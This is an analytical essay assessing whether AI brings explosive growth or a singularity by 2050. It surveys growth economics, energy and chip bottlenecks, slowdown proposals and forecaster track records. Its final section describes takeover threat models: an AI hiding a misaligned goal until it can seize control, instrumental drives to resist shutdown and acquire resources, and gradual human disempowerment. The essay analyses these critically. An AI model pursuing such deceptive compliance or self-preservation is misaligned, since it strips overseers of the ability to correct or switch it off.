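The growth test requires an economy that grows several times faster than before, and the economist Robin Hanson found that something like this has already happened twice. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the last two million years into three "modes" of exponential growth in world output: hunting, farming and industry. Hanson estimated that output grew about a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before.

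If the economy now doubles every 15 years, a mode a hundred times faster would double it every 55 days. Hanson had given a wider and mostly slower range in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, writing that the economy might move within about fifty years to a doubling time of one month to four years. Even a four-year doubling time, which means growth of 19% a year, would pass the growth test.

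Hanson claimed only that history "weakly suggests" a new growth mode, and that is about as much as the evidence can support. The three past modes provide only two transitions to learn from, and there are no economic records from the Stone Age.

Economic theory gives a better reason to take the possibility seriously. In an ordinary economy, people can build machines much faster than they can raise workers, so each extra machine eventually has fewer people to run it and adds less. If AI and robots could do all the work, people could build the workers too. Suppose a robot earns enough in ten years to pay for another, and its owner spends all the earnings on more robots. Ignoring wear and tear, the number of robots doubles about every seven years. If a robot pays for itself in one year, the number doubles about every eight months.

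That is fast exponential growth, and it becomes hyperbolic if the machines also do research, because a larger population of machines then invents better machines, which pay for themselves sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu examined this case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly would make the economy grow about ten times faster. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they did not think anyone should be highly confident either way.

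The outcome depends on how much of the work machines can do. If some essential job still needs humans and nothing else can replace that job, the first column of results in the elasticity table applies.

### Warning signs in the growth figures

Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, used economic data to try to tell whether such a take-off was approaching. In his model, as Hanson described it in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and capital can replace labour fairly easily. Growth therefore accelerates even though the pace of invention never changes.

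This gave Nordhaus six predictions to check. For example, productivity growth should rise, and almost all income should eventually go to owners of capital instead of workers. Four of the six trends were moving in the opposite direction from the predictions, and productivity growth was slowing. According to the Effective Altruism Forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

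Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no take-off had begun, but much weaker evidence about 2100. Hyperbolic growth that starts at 4% a year reaches only 8% halfway to the singularity, so anyone checking the figures before then would see nothing very unusual. His data also come from a time when AI could not do research.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the period of fastest economic growth is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that US total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.4% a year between 2004 and 2014. He argued that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine had transformed almost every part of life, which could happen only once, whereas computers had mostly changed communication, entertainment and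 office work.

Gordon's figures are a serious problem for anyone who, like Kurzweil, expects cheaper computing to transform the economy more or less automatically. Productivity growth fell after 1970 even as computers became enormously cheaper. His argument applies less to AI that can do most jobs, because no earlier computer could.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) go further than Gordon. They found strong evidence, in many countries and periods, that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains one point a year grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. This is almost the opposite of the law of accelerating returns. It also makes the case for automation more important, because adding people and computers to research the usual way has apparently not produced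 even steady exponential growth.

The latest US figures show no explosive growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Companies were spending roughly $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them, but Furman assumed that about three quarters of the extra investment was imported, which adds to other countries' output. His estimates exclude productivity gains from using AI, and he thought the signs of such gains were "debatable and not large".

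Economists at the Federal Reserve agree that the gains have been small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, wrote that a recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reported that US output per hour had grown by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but that total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively companies were using their workers and equipment, had grown by only 0.07%. One year of data is limited evidence, but if the economy were already growing several times faster, the change would be visible without such careful measurement.

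### Electricity, chips and money

AI companies already face physical limits. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency said that shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced chip packaging (which joins processors and memory into one unit) would last for some years. The data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can deliver, and companies will not build all of them.

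More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide were waiting for a grid connection, according to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, including wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The IEA estimated that yearly spending on grids must rise from $400 billion by about half by 2030.

Bottlenecks in power and hardware supply mostly cause delays of years. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts them for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging on a scale that runs up to six years. They have not stopped rapid growth so far. Asianet Newsable reports that the capacity of the 93 specialised AI data centres the IEA tracks rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. It will reach about 50 gigawatts once they are completed.

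Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year. If data centres grew at that rate until 2050, they would use 16,000 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly half of all the electricity the world generates today. Supplying that much would be very hard, but countries would have 24 years to do it, and more efficient chips and software would get more computing out of each unit of electricity. An electricity shortage would slow the growth of computing, but existing computers would remain. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would be worse, because a new chip factory takes several years to build and equip.

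Investors could also lose patience. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimated that US data centres could need investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032, and warned that companies increasingly borrow the money in ways that hide the risk. Furman simulated the end of the boom, including the loss of the AI stock gains, and found it would take about half a percentage point off US growth in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. A crash that exposed hidden debts might do more damage. But after telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, the internet kept growing on the cables they left behind.

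### Slow adoption, and whether AI can speed it up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Even when a laboratory invents a method quickly, diffusion is slow because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise and governments have to change laws.

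Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and trained people to work in them. They expected AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, American hospitals had adopted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and later research found that it missed two thirds of cases.

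So far the American economy fits this account well. Carollo and colleagues found that consumers and companies were taking up AI rapidly, but that most companies used it lightly or not at all. If AI took as long as electricity did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the big gains would come in the early 2060s, or in the early 2040s at twice the speed. Slow adoption is therefore one of the few obstacles that could by itself delay an economic transformation past 2050.

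In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published a joint statement with Lifland and others from the AI Futures Project, who expected superintelligence much sooner. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", a demanding form of human-level AI, arrived, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI can do everything people can, rather than how fast people adopt it.

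The electricity comparison does become weaker at that point. Unlike an electric motor, human-level AI could plan the redesign of a factory, manage the change and train the staff, or it could run a new company with no established practices to replace. Competitors would then have to adapt or go out of business. With capable robots, AI could also help build power lines and chip factories, which would reduce some of the physical bottlenecks as well as the organisational ones.

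This is a strong reply, but existing factories would have to build the first million robots from existing supplies of motors and metals. Rules that people have chosen also cause delays. AI could write a perfect planning application in a second, but it would still have to wait for the council's next monthly meeting. Voters may want to keep human judges and doctors even after machines are better at the work, and that preference could easily last for decades.

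Slow adoption would not necessarily delay an intelligence explosion, because the companies that build AI also use it the most. OpenAI's researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, while most companies barely use it.

### Slowing down on purpose

By 2026 many of the people building AI wanted the world to be able to slow its development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Clark, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. Shivam pointed out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they wanted the means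 to slow AI research but were not yet asking anyone to use them.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on nuclear missile treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, his two main warning signs were early evidence of self-improving AI and the break-in at Hugging Face.

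Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic would do even if the others did not. He also wanted the US government to let companies set safety standards together without breaking competition law, and to seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian countries. The Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability. A delay of that length might matter a great deal for safety, but it would hardly affect a forecast for 2050.

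Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed that progress should be slower. The opposition came from several directions:

- President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.
- David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, also quoted him as saying that their motives were not "purely altruistic".
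- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, backed Trump. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but objected to limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).
- The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

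Sacks has a point, since a company can slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks after its agents misbehaved. But a rival would probably overtake a company that stopped for two years. Sacks suggests that the companies all agree to stop, which Amodei feared competition law might prevent. The *Global Times* response is more worrying for Amodei's plan, because any American government would find it hard to defend a slowdown that leaves out China.

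The investor Gene Munster expected competition to limit any slowdown to the equivalent of dropping from 200 miles an hour to 195. At the slower speed, four years of progress would take about five weeks longer. Amodei has kept trying to bring about a slowdown, and he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

Voters have slowed some construction more directly. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and opposed the centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A developer who loses a vote can usually build in another county or country, so these results might delay individual projects by a year or two. A national US ban would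 be much more serious.

An international agreement to stop developing more capable AI could delay a transition for decades if governments kept enforcing it. Inspectors would find violations more easily at first, since the most advanced AI needs huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city, but their job would become harder every year as computing became cheaper. If chips kept improving at the rate Epoch AI measured, computing power that cost $1 billion when governments signed the treaty would cost about $1 million seventeen years later, and better software could lower the price further. Inspectors would then have to find projects small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

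## What experts and forecasters expect by 2050

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1960s, and nearly all the dates that have passed were too early. In the past two years, however, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Dates that have come and gone

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good was more careful, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. A forecast like that can be reasonable and still fail, but he badly misjudged how close researchers were, since no machine could hold an ordinary conversation in 2000.

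In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need about ten trillion calculations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010. They did so in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) names Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, as pioneers of forecasting human-level AI by estimating when computers will match the brain's computing power. Moravec's case shows that this method gives, at best, the earliest date that human-level AI could arrive.

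Ten years later, in *Robot*, Moravec predicted human-level machines in 2040 and machines far beyond us in 2050. Those dates haven't arrived, but he seems to have been wrong about the order in which abilities would develop. He expected robots to reach roughly the level of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and a human, at about one step per decade, so abstract reasoning would come last. Instead, AI was proving famous theorems before any robot had a monkey's dexterity.

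Vinge's forecast window has four years left, and Kurzweil's and Warwick's most important dates haven't arrived yet, so there are very few forecasts with known outcomes to learn from.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups, including the hundred most-cited AI researchers and people who had attended conferences on AGI, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median answer was an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years, but gave it only a 10% chance of following within two. The sample probably underrepresents skeptics, because many respondents had attended a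 conference about human-level AI, and people who think it impossible tend not to go to such conferences.

AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation*.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
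|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast task date moved nineteen years earlier in eight years, with the biggest jump after the release of ChatGPT. The last survey was published in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

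The two right-hand columns contradict each other. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation, and the dates in the last column should never be later than those in the column before it. In 2024, the change of wording moved the answer by 56 years, from before 2050 to almost the end of the century. AI Impacts acknowledged that researchers had given "very different answers" to the two questions in every earlier round too, and Portfolio reports that the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the occupation version began with particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people think about obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

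Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. Researchers tend to give later dates when the question names a year and asks for a probability than when it names a probability and asks for a year. Combining the answers also takes judgement. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, described the choices involved in fitting a curve to each set and merging the curves. Different ways of merging can give different dates. For example, if one researcher is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2130, the average of their dates is 2080, but the average of their probabilities reaches 50% in 2030.

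The survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016 and published in 2017 asked about an intelligence explosion as well as human-level AI. The argument it presented was roughly that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the researchers who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

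Many of the doubters were probably objecting to the five-year deadline and not to the tenfold speed-up. In the 2022 survey, which had a different sample, the median researcher gave an 80% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, perhaps by a factor of ten, within thirty years of machines outperforming people at every task. A speed-up that takes thirty years would eventually pass the growth test, but on the dates researchers gave in 2022, that might not happen until the 2080s.

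AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all of the earlier survey questions word for word, which makes the rounds easy to compare but also preserves the contradiction between tasks and occupations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous AI developer but disagreed about what would happen after that.

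### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The most careful current forecast comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Under the institute's strict definition, a commercial system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a human.

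In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, or about 20% overall. These overall figures are approximate because they multiply medians of separate answers. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

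The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being a technology of the century, like electricity, a 24% chance of being a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance of reaching the top level, which Silver reserves for changes comparable to the rise of humans. That top level is the closest the panel's answers come to a singularity, although it measures importance rather than speed. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters by more. All of these answers predate METR's report on Anthropic and the mathematical proofs of the autumn.

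An October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers produced much earlier dates, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, which adds up to about two thirds by around 2031. Yet 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so some respondents evidently expect one soon or have a low bar for AGI. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than beating nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

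Cybernews's question about recursive self-improvement had a similar problem. A quarter of the researchers said it already exists, although Anthropic says it does not. The definition required only that an AI help create a better version of itself and that the process continue with little human intervention, so today's coding agents could qualify under a generous reading. The survey is recent, but it is too small and too loosely worded to outweigh the panel.

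Anyone can submit and revise predictions on the forecasting website Metaculus. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system that can withstand expert questioning in a Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions and do well on tests in many subjects. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the users' median date had fallen from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. Longterm Wiki's April 2026 copy of the site shows a median of August 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters. The two later medians are only ten months apart, although AI advanced greatly in the three years between them. The robotics requirement may explain some of this, since progress in areas such as mathematics would not satisfy it.

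The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In September, the group said superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In October, Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

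Following METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress.

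They reached 2027 in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending the trend in its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company over a short period.

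Their full mathematical model had implied that the acceleration METR reported was very unlikely. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that contained such an acceleration, and in those the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Updating this way is sensible if the model is basically right, but a surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the team could not settle on an explanation.

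The team's dates have also moved by years within a few months, so they could easily move again. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, before the November update brought it forward. In January, he and Kokotajlo each gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive until well into the next century.

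Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the same report, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and thought some people were overreacting. He pointed out that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates make large differences to the date. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that even in AI safety circles, most people expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. It also described how small these circles are. Cotra, for example, is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member whose warnings were among the starkest. If ten people in such a group bring their dates forward after reading one report whose main evidence is secret, their new forecasts are closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

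### Who got the last two years wrong

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared recent forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

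| Who forecast what | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
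| AI researchers, AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, so the typical forecaster did worse than he did on both tests. The worst forecast was the one on mathematics in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, where the researchers were wrong by 28 years within two years of answering. The panel did better in 2025, but its members disagreed widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that the most confident quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

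AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to point the other way. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too optimistic, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that hospitals would soon not need new radiologists. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, and bold predictions get more attention, whereas Todd looked mostly at numerical forecasts by people who had no product to sell. Both findings can therefore be true, and five predictions are a very small sample.

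These errors are weaker evidence about a singularity than they look in the table, because most of them share one cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd says he often forecast a pace midway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did that would underestimate the results on almost every test, so a dozen such misses amount to one repeated mistake.

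Forecasters expected AI's progress in mathematics and programming years too late, and they may well be making the same mistake about other intellectual work. This is a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat earlier than the panel's 2050. The benchmark errors are weaker evidence about a feedback loop. In mid-2026, benchmark scores were running fairly close to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, but Second Thoughts pointed out that the boost AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Because estimates of this boost went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within months, the boost is probably hard to measure as well as growing fast.

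Revenue is even weaker evidence, because it reflects demand for AI rather than whether AI is improving itself. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year. The AI Futures Project calculated that at this rate their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy's output, around the end of 2031, but warned that revenue trends change all the time.

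Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, but they underestimated what it would be able to do.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI over decades. The best-known evidence of superforecasters' skill is a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The year 2050 is more than 8,000 days away. AI systems now match superforecasters on short-term questions, but they have no long-term track record either.

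### From human-level AI to a singularity

Someone can be 95% sure of human-level AI by 2050 and much less sure of a singularity. The following example uses invented numbers and takes "singularity" to mean a world that passes the growth test.

- The chance of human-level AI by 2050 is 95%.
- If it arrives, there is a 50% chance that AI research keeps speeding up.
- If research keeps speeding up, there is a 60% chance that the economy takes off by 2050, despite slow trials, power shortages and any treaty.
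- If research does not keep speeding up, there is still a 10% chance of a take-off, because robots could build more robots.

Half of 60% plus half of 10% gives a 35% chance that human-level AI would lead to a take-off. Multiplying that by 95% gives a 33% chance of a singularity by 2050.

If this person were certain of human-level AI, the answer would rise only to 35%. Raising the chance that research keeps speeding up from 50% to 80% would bring it to 47.5%. The fourth line matters because listing many conditions for an event and omitting the other ways it could happen can make it look unlikely.

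Published forecasts mostly concern the first line. In the table, "panel" means the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and an asterisk marks forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown. The Cybernews figures are shares of researchers, not probabilities. The Metaculus range for 2030 combines the April median with its users' February estimate of a 25% chance by 2029.

| Milestone | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
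|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Panel: below 20%. Metaculus: 25–50%. AI Futures: 35–65% before 2028* | Panel: about 20%. AI Impacts survey: just under 50% for every task. Metaculus: over 50% | Panel: about 40%. AI Impacts survey: over 50% for every task, under 50% for every occupation |
| Automated AI research | AI Futures: likely in 2027* | No figure | Cybernews: 83% of researchers expect self-improving AI by about 2051, on a loose definition |
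| Superintelligence | Kokotajlo, in October: about 50% by 2029 | No figure | Cybernews: 13% of researchers expect it to take more than 25 years |
| Explosive growth | No figure | No figure; the nearest is the panel's 11% for a change comparable to the rise of humans | No figure |

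## Machine dominance: how machines might end up in charge

These forecasts don't establish who would be in charge afterwards, because people could still run an economy that doubled every four years. Machine dominance is the separate claim that autonomous machines, not humans, would make the decisions that shape the world. Machines could take control by force, drift into it or be given it by people who want them to have it.

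Machines dominate only if people can no longer overrule them in practice (the control test). Counting the decisions machines make is not enough to establish this. Computers already make a large share of stock market trades, but an exchange can still halt trading. The machines must also be autonomous. A dictator who used obedient AI to watch and punish everyone might be as bad as any machine ruler, but a human would still be in charge.

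### Ability, goals and power

Being smarter than humans would not by itself put machines in charge. A chess program plays better than any human, but it does nothing to stop someone from closing it, because it has no goal beyond the game.

We can test whether a machine has goals by looking only at its behaviour. Newman, Birhane and colleagues, in *AI & Agency*, point out that a dropped object stops when it hits the ground, whereas a person who wants to go deeper can fetch a shovel, and then a drill if necessary. By this test, a machine has a goal if it finds another route to the same result when something blocks the first one. We can call the goal the machine's own, in the sense that matters here, if the machine keeps pursuing it when the people responsible for the machine would want it to stop.

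Having goals does not bring power either. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. An AI with one email account has a little of this capacity, and so does a fox, but neither decides how people farm. Warwick's imaginary superhuman, dropped into the Thames in concrete boots, would drown despite having plenty of ability and presumably wanting to live.

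A machine could also hold power without having goals. If every bank used the same program to score loan applications, and nobody dared to ignore its scores, that program would decide who could borrow money to buy a house. So machines could become dominant even if AI never wants anything.

### Takeover

In the best-known path, a company builds a system that plans better than people do, but training gives it a goal slightly different from the intended one. The system predicts that people would correct the goal if they noticed, so it behaves well until it can win a conflict, then takes control in a way nobody can undo.

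The main argument for expecting machines to end up in charge is that power is useful for almost any goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises it as the claim that a few intermediate goals help with almost every final goal, so advanced AIs will pursue them whatever their final goals are. For example, a machine that runs a hospital and a machine that makes paperclips would both need electricity, and both would fail if someone switched them off.

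As a simplified example, suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one possible future, or stay on, which leaves nine others open. If we picked its goal at random, so that each of the ten futures was equally likely to be the one that best met the goal, staying on would be the better choice nine times out of ten.

But companies train their systems to be helpful and to accept correction rather than giving them random goals, and Omohundro himself wrote only that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Anyone who expects the drives to appear therefore has to explain why efforts to counteract them would fail. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offered an explanation in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different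 goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them.

A further objection is that a goal can favour power without making rebellion worthwhile. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises the possibility that instrumental convergence holds only weakly, or does not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. Suppose the best possible outcome for a system is worth 1, and a failed rebellion, after which people delete it, is worth 0. If the system gets 0.9 by doing what people ask, rebellion makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90%. If obedience gets it just 0.01, a 2% chance is enough.

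The danger therefore depends on how ambitious the AI's goal is. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has little to gain from running the world. Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that companies are training AI on longer and more open-ended projects, which may well reward more ambitious goals. They can add that, with huge numbers of agents in the world, a takeover would require only some of them to go wrong. This is a good reply, but Andrew's answer to Warwick applies here too, since loyal machines could help stop the others.

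Christiano, the OpenAI board member who previously led safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of lectures on this path in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, list the advantages he thinks AIs would have over people: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hoped that they would do better. This estimate is his judgement, so nobody can check it as they can check Kurzweil's arithmetic. Speaking for himself and not for the board, he also saw a risk that a swarm of AI models could overthrow a government as early as 2027. Mother Jones noted that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested.

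### Gradual loss of influence

Machines could also end up in charge even if none of them disobeyed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Thousands of people help grow, ship and make a cup of coffee because they want wages, and you can buy it because someone pays you for your work.

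If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers and oversight will lose customers to one that doesn't. People will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, and so become less useful even before AI takes those jobs. As wages shrink, people will also have less influence as customers.

A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on oil money and can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Rulers have also always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that limit.

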